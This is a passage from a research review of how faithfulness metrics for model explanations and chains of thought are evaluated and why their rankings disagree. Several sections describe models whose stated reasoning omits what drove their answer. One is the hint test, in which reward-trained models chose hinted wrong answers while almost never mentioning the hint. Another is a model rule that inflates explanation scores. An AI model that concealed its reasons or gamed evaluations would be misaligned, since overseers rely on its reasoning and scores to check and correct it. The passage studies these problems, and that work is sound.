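Two more metrics, monotonicity and infidelity, did not correlate with the rest, mainly because they gave most explanations nearly the same score rather than because they define faithfulness differently. Monotonicity is 1 if the model's output rises at every step as features are added back to an empty input, and 0 otherwise. Even a tiny fluctuation can result in a 0, so nearly every explanation scored 0. Infidelity was almost the same for all the methods except the two based on attention. In M4, however, infidelity had agreed moderately with two other metrics.

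### A theoretical reason to expect reversals

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, give a mathematical reason why no method should rank first on every test. They show that eight methods, including LIME, Kernel SHAP, occlusion, plain gradients and Integrated Gradients, each fit a simple, usually linear, model to the complicated one in some neighbourhood of the input. The methods differ in the neighbourhood they use and in how they measure the error. For example, plain gradients use tiny changes to the input, while occlusion removes parts of it.

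Their "no free lunch" theorem concerns what happens outside that neighbourhood. Let 𝒢 be the set of simple models that a method can choose from, and let ℓ measure the error at a point. The distance between *f* and this set is the worst error that even the best simple model makes:

$$d(f, \mathcal{G}) = \min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \; \max_{x} \; \ell\big(f(x), g(x)\big)$$

However well an explanation fits in its own neighbourhood, its largest error in some other neighbourhood is at least *d*(*f*, 𝒢), because every simple model, including the one the method chose, has an error at least that large somewhere. A tester who checks that neighbourhood will find it.

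A small constructed example shows how this can reverse a ranking. Take the model *f*(*x*) = *x*₁² + 1.5*x*₂ at the input (1, 1).

| | *x*₁ | *x*₂ | More important feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution by gradients | 2.0 | 1.5 | *x*₁ |
| Attribution by Integrated Gradients, baseline (0, 0) | 1.0 | 1.5 | *x*₂ |
| Change in output when the feature rises by 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.15 | *x*₁ |
| Change in output when the feature drops to 0 | 1.0 | 1.5 | *x*₂ |

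Gradients score better on tests that make small changes to the input, while Integrated Gradients scores better on tests that delete features. Each method correctly describes how the model responds to the kind of change it scores better on.

The conflicting results for LIME and SHAP fit this pattern. LIME did better when Spieker and colleagues shifted features by a fixed amount, which resembles how LIME samples around an input. SHAP did better on Faithfulness Estimate, which replaces features with a baseline, as SHAP does. The two studies also used different data, models and settings, so how the features were changed may not fully explain the conflict. Pereira and colleagues suspect that LIME did worse because its neighbourhood width was badly chosen.

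The theorem's assumptions limit how far it applies to benchmarks. The simple models must be unable to reproduce *f*. If *f* is itself linear and 𝒢 contains all linear models, the distance is zero and the theorem is vacuous. The tester must also be able to choose any neighbourhood, including one full of out-of-distribution inputs that no user would care about. A benchmark that fixes one way of altering inputs does not allow this. The theorem also concerns the error of a single explanation, not the order of two methods. It gives a good reason to expect rankings to reverse when the metric changes, but it does not imply that a ranking must change when only the data or the model does.

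### Averaging ranks over many settings

If rankings vary, a benchmark could still be used to recommend the method with the best average rank over many settings. The constructed example below ranks four methods in three settings, with 1 as the best rank.

| Method | Setting 1 | Setting 2 | Setting 3 | Average rank | Average rank with only A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2.00 | **1.33** |
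| B | 2 | 2 | 1 | **1.67** | 1.67 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.67 | |
| D | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.67 | |

Method B has the best average rank, although method A beats it in two of the three settings. This result depends on including C and D, which lose to B in every setting. Without them, A's worst rank is 2 instead of 4, and A has the best average. Adding or removing a poor method can therefore change which method a benchmark recommends.

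Method B suits a user who can't predict the setting and wants to avoid a very poor result, while Method A is better for a user whose task resembles setting 1 or 2. The average rank does not help the second user, who needs to know which setting is closest to their own.

Duan and colleagues combine their 26 rankings in a more elaborate way. For each pair of methods, they find the share *P* of settings in which method *p* beats method *q*. They then look for one score *κ* per method such that the differences match the log-odds of winning:

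$$\kappa_p - \kappa_q = \ln\frac{P}{1 - P}$$

Inverting the formula converts the gap between two scores into a probability. The last column gives the implied chance that each method beats the one below it in a setting drawn at random from the 26.

| Method | Score | Implied chance of beating the next method |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 2.32 | 56% |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.07 | 73% |
| DeepLift | 1.08 | 76% |
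| Plain gradients | −0.05 | 54% |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | −0.22 | 51% |
| Guided backpropagation | −0.26 | 67% |
| Guided Grad-CAM | −0.97 | 95% |
| Deconvolution | −3.97 | |

Gradient × input ranks first, but this means little because it has only a slightly better than even chance of beating Integrated Gradients. The methods ranked fourth to sixth are almost tied. Only deconvolution, in last place, is much more likely to lose to the method ranked just above it than to beat it.

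This scoring has some of the same weaknesses as an average rank. Eight methods form 28 pairs, which give 28 equations that eight scores generally can't all satisfy. The usual solution is least squares, which makes each method's score an average of its log-odds against the others. In the constructed case, B would again finish above A because it has a perfect record against C and D. A perfect record also makes the log-odds infinite, so whoever computes the scores has to choose a cap.

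The choice of settings also implicitly weights Meta-Rank's leaderboard. Ten of the 26 settings use aerial images and only four use Places-365, so the leaderboard partly reflects which networks Duan and colleagues had available. They hope that a wide range of settings will neutralise the bias from removing pixels. Averaging can cancel errors that favour different methods, but if removing pixels favours the same method on every network, adding settings will only make the biased ranking look more certain.

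*DocXEval* ranks thirteen methods for each dataset and model, averages the ranks, and tests which pairs of methods differ significantly, to show when a gap could be due to chance. Many pairs did not differ significantly, even when their average ranks were far apart. Saifullah and colleagues advise caution about ranking one method above another and recommend testing on several datasets and models first.

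A significant difference between two methods would not guarantee that their order holds in every setting. Eight datasets and four models make 32 settings. A method that beat its rival in 23 of them would pass a sign test at the 5% level despite losing in the other nine.

### Methods that keep their place

Some results hold across many settings within a study. Deconvolution was consistently weak in Meta-Rank, as was SmoothGrad for text in M4. In DocXEval, occlusion had the best average rank for faithfulness. The next three methods were raw attention, Integrated Gradients and Feature Ablation, not necessarily in that order, and the simpler gradient methods did badly on most metrics. These patterns were broadly similar across DocXEval's three tasks.

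Far fewer results carry over from one study to another. Five methods appear in both Meta-Rank and *DocXEval*:

| Method | Photographs (Duan and colleagues) | Scanned documents (Saifullah and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 1st of 8 | Among the weakest of 13 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2nd of 8 | Among the top four for faithfulness |
| DeepLift | 3rd of 8 | Among the weakest of 13 |
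| Plain gradients | 4th of 8 | Among the weakest of 13 |
| Guided backpropagation | 6th of 8 | Among the weakest of 13 |

Only Integrated Gradients does well in both. Gradient × input goes from first place to the bottom group, and averaging may be part of the reason. Saifullah and colleagues average the attributions within each word, and Atanasova and colleagues found that this version of gradient × input did very badly with BERT. Averaging can't be the only cause, because Integrated Gradients was averaged the same way and still did well.

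Even when one method beats another in every comparison on one benchmark, the ranking may not hold on another. In ERASER, LIME beat attention in all fourteen comparisons. In *DocXEval*, raw attention is among the four most faithful methods on average, and LIME is not. The two benchmarks use different models, documents and metrics, and they also run LIME under different conditions. Saifullah and colleagues gave LIME 200 altered copies of each input in *DocXEval*, while a document can have hundreds or thousands of separate features. They attribute Kernel SHAP's poor results to this shortage of samples and note that LIME has the same limitation. More samples might restore LIME's lead, but would require an impractical amount of computation on documents of this size.

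## Whether the metrics can tell faithful explanations from unfaithful ones

When two metrics rank LIME and SHAP in opposite orders, it would help to know which metric better detects faithfulness. Researchers can't check this directly because they don't have the true explanation of a trained network. Instead, they collect pairs of explanations in which one is, or very probably is, more faithful than the other, and count how often a metric gives that one the better score.

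### Diagnosticity

Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, named this frequency diagnosticity. Write *u* ≻ *v* if explanation *u* is more faithful than *v*, and *u* ≻_F *v* if the metric *F* gives *u* the better score. Then:

$$D(F) = P(u \succ_F v \mid u \succ v)$$

A benchmark averages over many inputs, so a metric can be useful even if it is often wrong about single ones. A metric that produced random scores would favour the more faithful of two methods on about 50% of inputs. Suppose a metric does so on 55%, and its errors are independent. Across 1,000 inputs, there is then a more than 99% chance that it will favour the more faithful method on most of them. At 45%, it will favour the less faithful method just as reliably, because averaging reduces random errors but not systematic ones.

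To obtain pairs, Chan and colleagues assumed that any real explanation method is more faithful than random numbers. Each pair contained a randomly chosen method's explanation of a network's prediction and an attribution that gave every word a random number. The methods were LIME, word omission (delete one word and record the fall in output), and two versions each of plain gradients and Integrated Gradients. There were 8,000 pairs for each combination of network (BERT or a convolutional network) and dataset (SST, IMDB or AG-News). The table gives average diagnosticity over the three datasets and the average number of times the model must run to score one explanation.

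| Metric | What it measures | BERT | Convolutional network | Model runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | Fall in output without the top words | 76.7% | 75.5% | 5 |
| Sufficiency | Fall in output with only the top words | 73.6% | 75.1% | 5 |
| Monotonicity | Correlation between attributions and output as words return, least important first | 73.3% | 74.9% | 87 |
| Correlation | Correlation between attributions and the effects of deleting single words | 66.9% | 71.0% | 87 |
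| Decision flip, fraction of tokens | Share of words to delete before the prediction changes | 67.6% | 64.0% | 39 |
| Decision flip, most informative token | Whether deleting the top word changes the prediction | 8.1% | 10.5% | 1 |

Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which have high diagnosticity and need little computation. They suggest that the fraction-of-tokens metric is affected by model bias, because if a network predicts the same class for an empty input as for the full text, deleting words will rarely change the prediction, however good the explanation is.

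The metric in the last row scores 8.1%, far below chance, mostly because Chan and colleagues count ties as failures. Deleting one word seldom changes a prediction, so both explanations in a pair usually score 0. If each tie counted as half a success, the metric would score at most 54% with BERT. It would still be a poor metric, but because it rarely distinguishes two explanations, not because it favours random ones.

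### Why random numbers are an easy opponent

Some of the pairs may be in the wrong order, since a real method can fail on a particular text. Chan and colleagues prove that if each pair is in the right order with probability above 1 − ε, the estimated diagnosticity is off by less than ε. They assume that ε is small but do not measure it. If ε were 5%, the error could exceed the gap between comprehensiveness and monotonicity with BERT. This assumption is open to some doubt because two of the six methods average their attributions within each word. Atanasova and colleagues found that this averaging put gradient × input below random scores on film reviews with BERT, although their figure combined faithfulness with four other properties.

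Some of the methods also work like the metrics. Word omission sets each attribution equal to the effect of deleting that word. The correlation metric compares attributions with these same effects, so word omission always scores a perfect 1. About a sixth of the pairs come from word omission, and the metric almost always scores the faithful explanation higher in those pairs. Without these pairs, the metric's diagnosticity with BERT would be about 60% ((66.9 − 16.7)/83.3) instead of 66.9%.

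A metric that always separates real explanations from random numbers may still be unable to rank real methods against each other, which a benchmark has to do. M4's SynScore, for example, easily separates real methods from random orderings but hardly separates the real methods from each other. Chan and colleagues' test would not penalise a metric for that.

Metrics could be tested against more realistic unfaithful explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a study in which a brain scan and standard statistics appeared to detect social emotions in a dead fish, collects cases where interpretability methods produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. It proposes repeating any analysis on a control network and comparing the results. The control could have random weights throughout, random weights in one block, or only part of the usual training.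 The paper also calls passing such a check a low bar. These controls could supply better pairs for diagnosticity, since an explanation computed from a partly trained copy of the network would look much more like a real one than random numbers do.

Common metrics sometimes fail even to distinguish real explanation methods from random attributions. In *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations*, Wu, Kang and colleagues (2024) scored ten explanation methods and random attributions on three image transformers and three photo datasets, using AOPC and three similar deletion metrics. Random attributions did about as well as some of the real methods and better than others. An example with a photograph of a linnet suggests why. The network's confidence fell by more than 0.9 after the top 30% of pixels were removed and then hardly changed, whether the pixels were ranked by a method designed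 for transformers, by raw attention or by random numbers.

Wu and colleagues propose a different metric, SaCo, which divides the image into groups of pixels by importance and removes each group separately. It then compares every pair of groups. If the group with the higher attribution also has the larger effect on the output, the difference between the two attributions counts as positive; otherwise it counts as negative. The score is the sum of these differences divided by the sum of their absolute values. Suppose three groups have attributions of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and removing them lowers the output by 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2. The differences are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, and only the last pair is in the wrong order, so the score is (0.3 + 0.5 − 0.2)/1.0 = 0.6.

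Random attributions score about zero on SaCo, as they should, but this follows from the formula and doesn't show that SaCo ranks real methods correctly. The ranking also depends on the number of groups. On ImageNet, ATTCAT ranks sixth of ten methods with five groups and second with twenty.

### Editing a model to create known answers

Random text is too easy a comparison for testing metrics on written explanations, since any metric could give gibberish a low score. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) create pairs of fluent explanations that support the same answer, but only one explanation in each pair is consistent with the model's beliefs. They call the resulting measure causal diagnosticity.

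Their example starts with the question "Is Paris the capital of France?" The procedure then goes as follows:

1. Edit one copy of a language model so that it treats Berlin as the capital of France.
2. Edit a second copy so that it treats London as the capital.
3. Both copies should now answer "no". Pair the explanation "No, because Berlin is the capital of France" with "No, because London is the capital of France".
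4. Score both explanations on the first copy. The metric succeeds if the Berlin explanation gets the higher score.

Both explanations are false, equally fluent and almost the same length, so a metric can't rank them correctly by detecting truth or good writing. The correct ranking would be reversed for the London copy.

Zaman and Srivastava mainly edit the model by putting the new fact in its prompt, a technique called in-context editing. As a check, they also use MEMIT, which changes the model's weights. They apply the idea to four tasks:

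| Task | Example question | Difference between the two copies | Shared answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking | Is Rihanna a singer? | She is a researcher, or a lawyer | No |
| Analogy | Athens is to Greece as Paris is to which country? | Paris is the capital of France, or only a city there | France |
| Object counting | How many of apple, dog and grape are fruit? | The apple is a fruit and the dog an animal, or the reverse | 2 |
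| Multi-hop reasoning | Does Baldwin have more children than Eastwood, who has 7? | Baldwin has 4 children, or 3 | No |

The analogy and counting tasks have 1,000 questions each, and the multi-hop task has 200. The models are Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, both small by current standards. Zaman and Srivastava used templates or another model to write most of the explanations, because the edited models' own explanations did not always mention the edited fact.

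Five of the metrics apply to a chain of thought, the reasoning text that a language model writes before its answer. Early Answering cuts the text short. Filler Tokens replaces it with dots. Adding Mistakes inserts an error, and Paraphrasing rewords the text. For the first three, a larger fall in the model's confidence in its answer means a more faithful explanation; for Paraphrasing, a smaller fall does. CC-SHAP checks whether the same input words contribute to the explanation and to the answer. These are the diagnosticity scores, rounded to two decimals, with Qwen first and Gemma second, where 0.5 is the level of guessing:

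| Metric | Fact-checking | Analogy | Object counting | Multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler Tokens | 0.83 / 0.89 | 0.56 / 0.81 | 0.63 / 0.84 | 0.68 / 0.59 |
| Early Answering | 0.76 / 0.84 | 0.53 / 0.86 | 0.57 / 0.72 | 0.47 / 0.44 |
| Adding Mistakes | 0.53 / 0.43 | 0.59 / 0.64 | 0.61 / 0.58 | 0.54 / 0.40 |
| CC-SHAP | 0.56 / 0.60 | 0.32 / 0.94 | 0.54 / 0.51 | 0.44 / 0.49 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.56 / 0.53 | 0.54 / 0.43 | 0.43 / 0.39 | 0.45 / 0.53 |

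With both models, Filler Tokens scored significantly above 0.5 on every task and beat each of the other four metrics on every task except analogy. Zaman and Srivastava also tested simulatability and another version of CC-SHAP on explanations that a model writes after its answer. Simulatability measures how much an explanation helps a second model predict the first one's answer. All its scores were between 0.499 and 0.512.

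The analogy results deserve little weight, because most of the edits failed a check of whether they had worked. After a successful edit, the model should assign the faithful explanation a lower perplexity (a measure of how unexpected the text is) than the unfaithful one. This was true of nearly all the fact-checking pairs but fewer than half of the analogy pairs, probably because the models had learned the real capitals too well for the edits to override. Zaman and Srivastava call the analogy results unreliable. CC-SHAP's 0.94 with Gemma, the highest score in the table, is therefore no evidence that it works.

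### How the scoring rule changed the winner

An earlier version of the same study came to nearly the opposite conclusion. In it, Zaman and Srivastava reported that no metric beat 0.50 on every task with both models. These are the fact-checking scores from the two versions:

| Metric | Qwen, first version | Qwen, published | Gemma, first version | Gemma, published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler Tokens | 0.824 | 0.828 | 0.280 | 0.893 |
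| Early Answering | 0.752 | 0.756 | 0.416 | 0.838 |
| CC-SHAP | 0.559 | 0.559 | 0.598 | 0.598 |
| Simulatability | 0.013 | 0.501 | 0.077 | 0.507 |

Among other changes, the published version counts a tie as half a success, whereas the first version counted it as a failure, as Chan and colleagues did. This explains why simulatability jumped from 0.013 to 0.501. If the underlying scores stayed the same, the metric gave both explanations the same score in about 98% of pairs. Yes-or-no metrics rarely detect a difference this small. A version of Filler Tokens that records only whether the answer changed gets 0.500 with Qwen, compared with 0.828 for the version that uses the model's confidence.

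Ties can't account for the change in Filler Tokens with Gemma. Even if every failure had been a tie, the score would have risen only from 0.28 to 0.64. The other change was to the metric itself, which used only the size of the change in confidence in the first version and also uses its direction in the published version. Suppose the model's confidence in "no" is 0.90 with the faithful explanation, 0.60 with the unfaithful one and 0.80 with dots in place of an explanation.

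| Explanation | Confidence before | Confidence with dots | Size of change | Signed fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 | **0.10** |
| Unfaithful | 0.60 | 0.80 | **0.20** | −0.20 |

If the metric counts only the size of the change, the unfaithful explanation scores higher, because removing it changed the output more. Zaman and Srivastava argue for the signed version, reasoning that an explanation is not faithful if the model becomes more confident without it.

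These changes also reordered the metrics. Each of the five chain-of-thought metrics is compared with the other four in eight combinations of task and model, for a total of 32 comparisons per metric. In the first version, Paraphrasing won the most comparisons (22), and Filler Tokens won 13. In the published version, Filler Tokens won 29, and Paraphrasing won only 8, the fewest of the five.

The example also suggests that the success of Filler Tokens may not carry over to ordinary prompts. Once dots have replaced the text, the two explanations in a pair leave almost the same input, so the model's confidence afterwards is almost the same. The metric then ranks the explanations by how confident the model was before the replacement. With in-context editing, the prompt contains a sentence such as "Rihanna is a lawyer", and the faithful explanation repeats it. The metric may therefore succeed because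 a model is more confident when an explanation agrees with its prompt. That agreement is a sign of faithfulness in this experiment, but ordinary prompts contain no such sentence.

Results from the first version fit this suspicion. The fact-checking score of Filler Tokens with Qwen fell from 0.824 to 0.459 when MEMIT edited the weights, and to 0.475 when the model wrote its own explanations. But MEMIT's edits did much worse on the perplexity check for this task, so some of its pairs may have had the wrong labels. In the published study, template explanations and the model's own showed no significant difference on average, and the editing methods differed significantly only on fact-checking.

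The approach also can't test the many metrics that need the model to write a new explanation for an altered input, because the pair's known order would no longer apply. This rules out tests that put hints in prompts. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) reports that some chains of thought fail such a test but pass Filler Tokens.

Human labels could fill some of the gap. In *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), experts labeled chains of thought from four language models, judging more than 300 unfaithful and marking the steps responsible. Experts can spot reasoning that contradicts its own answer, but when an argument is coherent, they can't see whether the model used it or merely wrote it down. Jacovi and Goldberg opposed having people judge faithfulness for this reason.

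### Inputs unlike the training data

Most of these metrics, and nearly all the earlier ones, alter the input, so the output may change because the altered input is out of distribution rather than because the model has lost evidence it was using.

The problem remains when comparing two methods on the same model, because one method's deletions can leave stranger inputs than the other's. Deleting one whole sentence from a review leaves a shorter but ordinary review, while deleting the same number of words scattered through the text leaves broken sentences. If the model's confidence falls further in the second case, the method that picked scattered words gets the better comprehensiveness score, even if both methods found equally important evidence.

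Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, argue that a model's response to text with words deleted depends partly on its random starting weights, because training doesn't teach the model how to respond to such text. Two copies of a network with different starting weights could therefore agree on every real review, while the same explanation scores differently on each copy for reasons unrelated to what they learned about reviews.

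Zaman and Srivastava found signs of the problem in their own metrics. Early Answering originally cut explanations off mid-sentence. When they instead cut explanations where the remaining text was grammatical, the gap in diagnosticity between Qwen and Gemma narrowed on three of the four tasks. Filler Tokens originally replaced each character of an explanation with three dots. Replacing the whole explanation with just three dots improved the metric on three tasks and made little difference on the fourth.

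A more drastic remedy is to train a new model for which the altered inputs are normal. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019) introduced this test for images in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* and called it ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

1. Use an explanation method to rank the pixels of every training and test image.
2. Replace a fixed share of the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour.
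3. Train a new network on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

On ROAR, a larger fall in accuracy after retraining means a better method. After a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs were replaced, a retrained network was still about 64% accurate, compared with about 77% on intact photographs. Most of the fall in accuracy in an ordinary deletion test at that level must therefore come from the images being unfamiliar to the network, not from lost information. Several popular methods, including Integrated Gradients, did no better than a random ranking on ROAR. Chan and colleagues assume that Integrated Gradients is more faithful than random numbers when they order their pairs, so if ROAR is right, some of those pairs are in the wrong order.

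But ROAR tests a different model from the one the method explained. Suppose two features, *x*₁ and *x*₂, always have the same value in the data, and the original model uses only *x*₁. A faithful explanation identifies *x*₁. When ROAR removes *x*₁ and retrains, the new model learns to use *x*₂ and is just as accurate, so the correct explanation gets the worst possible score. ROAR measures how much information about the label remains in the data, which can differ from what the original model relied on. Madsen and colleagues' version computes a new explanation after each round of retraining, so it would find *x*₂ next, but that explanation would be of the retrained model.

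The retrained network could also learn to identify the class from the shape of the mask, which ROAD tries to prevent, so accuracy could stay high even after the real evidence is removed.

Hase and colleagues suggest changing the original training instead. If the network is trained from the start on texts with randomly removed words, the inputs in a deletion test are no longer unfamiliar, and the network doesn't need retraining for each explanation method. The test then applies to the network people use, but only if they use one trained this way, so it can't help someone who has to explain a model already in service. The researchers also compare five ways of removing words and find that some produce more unfamiliar inputs than others, so the choice still matters where retraining is impossible.

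### Checking consistency without known answers

*The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2023) introduced MetaQuantus, which tests metrics without needing pairs of known order. It uses two kinds of disturbance. The first is too small to matter, such as slight noise in the input or the network's weights. A good metric should give nearly the same scores as before and rank the explanation methods in the same order. The second is large enough to disrupt the network's behaviour, so the scores and rankings should change. MetaQuantus combines the results into one number from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

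One way to test a metric is to check that its scores stay steady under slight noise and change sharply when the model's weights are scrambled. These two checks detect metrics that are too noisy to use or that hardly respond to anything, but they can't establish what a metric responds to. A score for how concentrated an attribution is, for example, might pass both, yet a concentrated attribution can be completely unfaithful. Passing both checks is therefore necessary for a useful metric but not sufficient. The researcher must also decide which disturbances are small, and a change that hardly affects one network may disrupt another.

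### Raising a score without a better explanation

A metric can distinguish good explanations from bad ones in a fair test and still fail once people have a reason to raise their scores, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, show that one can dramatically raise a model's comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores without changing its predictions or explanations on ordinary inputs.

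The trick works because rationales and leftovers look different from complete texts, so a model can detect them and respond differently. Suppose the classifier in the invented film review example also rounded the probability of "positive" to 0 or 1 whenever the text looked incomplete.

| | Full review | Rationale alone | Remaining text | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
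|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| With the added rule | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.00 | −0.10 | 0.90 |

Both scores improve, even though the model treats real reviews exactly as before and the highlighted words are the same. Someone ranking models by these scores would conclude that the second model was easier to explain. Rescaling by the null difference or by the best possible score would not reliably prevent this, because those reference points also come from altered inputs.

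Hsia and colleagues also tested EVAL-X, a set of metrics meant to prevent such tricks. It scores a rationale with a separate model trained on randomly reduced texts, which is similar to Hase and colleagues' remedy. A simple method could still raise the scores arbitrarily by encoding the label in its choice of words. Training on reduced texts therefore addresses the problem of unfamiliar inputs in deletion tests but does not prevent manipulation.

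Ranking methods on a fixed model prevents anyone from adding a rule to the model, but someone can still search for whatever words get the best score, as Zhou and Shah did with their beam search.

Language models can also be trained to write explanations that score well. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* to see whether gains on one metric carry over to others. They sampled several chains of thought for each question, chose the best and worst by one metric, and trained the model towards the best. They used three models, two question-answering datasets, and a set of metrics including the four that corrupt a chain of thought (Early Answering, Filler Tokens, Adding Mistakes and Paraphrasing).

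Training a model for one of the four metrics improved its score on another in 45 of 72 cases on the first dataset and 51 of 72 on the second. If the gains were unrelated, and rises and falls were equally likely, about 36 would be improvements. The other metric didn't improve in the remaining cases, so some of what the models learned was specific to the target metric. Sun and colleagues infer that the metrics capture different aspects of faithfulness. The same pattern could arise if a model learned to satisfy one test, and the counts alone can't distinguish the two explanations. Either way, a higher score on the metric used for training is weak evidence that explanations have become more faithful in general.

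### Whether a validated metric stays valid elsewhere

Within ordinary text classification, validation results transfer fairly well across networks and datasets. In five of Chan and colleagues' six combinations of network and dataset, the top three metrics were comprehensiveness, sufficiency and monotonicity. Their order was less consistent, with comprehensiveness first in three of the six combinations and monotonicity in the other three. The metric that deletes only the top word ranked last in all six.

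The pattern does not hold across larger changes of setting. On text, comprehensiveness distinguished real explanations from random numbers about three times in four, but the closely related AOPC could not reliably do so on Wu and colleagues' image transformers. Changing only the task can also change how well a metric works. With Gemma, Early Answering identified the faithful explanation in 84% of fact-checking pairs but only 44% of multi-hop pairs. A researcher who validated it on simple facts and then used it on longer reasoning would get more wrong results than right ones.

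Some of that fall may be because the multi-hop pairs are harder to tell apart. Two multi-hop explanations can share every step but one, while the fact-checking explanations differ in the only fact that matters. Diagnosticity depends on the pairs as well as the metric, so Chan and colleagues' 77% for comprehensiveness, which comes from random attributions, can't be compared with the 89% for Filler Tokens, which comes from edited facts.

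Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, notes that researchers measure faithfulness differently for different forms of explanation and different applications, and doubts that any single metric is enough for all of them. The results on diagnosticity support the more specific view that a metric needs validation on the task and model where people will use it, with pairs of explanations that differ in faithfulness about as much as the ones it has to rank. Few published pairs meet the last condition, because a clearly wrong explanation is much easier to make than one slightly less faithful than another.

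## Whether one test can rank written explanations and chains of thought

A language model can explain its answer in words, either in a justification afterward or in a chain of thought beforehand. Such an explanation contains claims that a list of important words can't express, so researchers mostly use two other kinds of test. They plant a hint in the question and check whether the chain of thought mentions it, or they alter the chain of thought and check whether the answer changes. Most of the studies compare models rather than explanation methods.

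### Planting a hint

In April 2025, Anthropic published a hint test of two reasoning models, which are models trained to write long chains of thought. The test works as follows:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that favours a different option, such as a note that a Stanford professor recommends A.
3. Keep the cases where the model switches to the hinted option.
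4. Count how often the chain of thought mentions the hint as a reason. Higher is better.

Averaged over all types of hint, DeepSeek R1 mentioned the hint in 39% of cases and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 25%. The order reverses for a group of more worrying hints, such as a message that the model has gained unauthorised access to the answer. Claude mentioned these in 41% of cases and R1 in 19%. The mix of hints can therefore determine which model ranks first, just as the mix of classes can for attributions.

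The score also changes with training. When the researchers rewarded models for choosing hinted wrong answers, the models learned to choose them more than 99% of the time, but in most test scenarios they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time.

Anthropic acknowledges that the questions were easy enough for the models to answer without a chain of thought. On harder tasks, a model may have to write down more of what it uses, so a ranking from quiz questions may not hold there.

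### Altering the chain of thought

The alteration tests don't require a hint. Zaman and Srivastava used four of them in their experiments with edited facts and measured how the model's confidence in its answer changed.

Tests with the same name can differ considerably. The table compares the versions Sun and colleagues used with those in *The Reliance Hypothesis* (Resck, Sun and colleagues, 2026).

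| Test | Sun and colleagues | Resck and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Early Answering | Cut the chain before it reaches the answer | Keep only the first third |
| Filler Tokens | Replace the chain with meaningless symbols | Replace every character with a dot |
| Adding Mistakes | Put an error in one step and let the model rewrite the rest | Replace one word with its opposite |
| Paraphrasing | Reword the first part and let the model rewrite the rest; the answer should stay the same | Reword the first three quarters and let the model rewrite the rest; a change counts as reliance on the chain |

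The two versions of Paraphrasing are scored in opposite directions. The test is meant to preserve the chain's meaning, so a faithful chain should still lead to the same answer. But Resck and colleagues found that their paraphrases altered the chains substantially and changed the answer twice as often as Adding Mistakes did, so they treated Paraphrasing as a way of corrupting the chain. Any disagreement between the two versions would be partly due to one version's paraphrases not preserving meaning as intended.

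Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CASE*, add two tests that replace whole texts. One swaps the chain for a chain that leads to a different answer, and the answer should change. The other keeps the chain but swaps the question, and the answer should stay the same. The second test reflects a strict definition of faithfulness, on which the question may affect the answer only through the chain:

$$p(y \mid z, x) = p(y \mid x)$$

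Here *z* is the question, *x* is the chain of thought and *y* is the answer. A model that writes a useful chain but also uses the question directly when it answers would not meet this definition.

### Why hint tests and alteration tests disagree

In this invented example, a note in the question recommends option C, and two models switch from B to C.

| | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | Argues for C without mentioning the note | Gives the note as the reason for choosing C |
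| Answer when dots replace the chain | B | C |
| Hint test | Fails | Passes |
| Filler Tokens | Passes | Fails |

Both results are correct because the tests measure different things. The hint test checks whether the chain mentions what influenced the answer, and Filler Tokens checks whether the answer depends on the chain. The note influences Model P's answer through the chain, but the chain doesn't mention that influence. Model Q's chain describes the note's influence accurately but has no effect on the answer. More precise scores would not remove this conflict, or the one between the faithfulness specifications that Shanklin and colleagues compare.

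Tests disagree in the same way on real chains of thought. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* reports that, for some models, more than half of the chains that failed a hint test were faithful according to other metrics. It also finds that a hint can change a prediction through the chain even when the chain never mentions the hint, as with model P. The paper argues that the hint test wrongly counts incomplete explanations as unfaithful, since any short text must leave out much of the model's computation.

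How much an omission matters depends on the reader's purpose. Someone checking whether a model uses stolen answers needs to know about model P's hidden reason, no matter how much its answer depends on the chain. Someone who wants to correct a model's answer by correcting its reasoning will find model P's chain more useful than model Q's.

Some hint-test failures may occur because the limit on output length is too tight. When models could generate more text, they mentioned the hint in up to 90% of cases in some settings. A ranking of models tested with a tight limit may therefore partly reflect how briefly each one writes.

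Alteration tests can also check different claims about a single step. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) scores a step's necessity and sufficiency separately. A step can be sufficient without being necessary if another step repeats it, as with redundant evidence in a film review.

### Changing only the judge

Even researchers who agree on the hint test need a way to decide whether a chain mentions the hint. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, kept the models' outputs fixed and changed only this step. He gave 498 multiple-choice questions to twelve models whose weights are publicly available. Each question came with five types of hint, all pointing to a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases, and three judges assessed every one:

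- A keyword detector searched for 38 patterns, such as "the professor suggested". It counted 74.4% of the chains as faithful.
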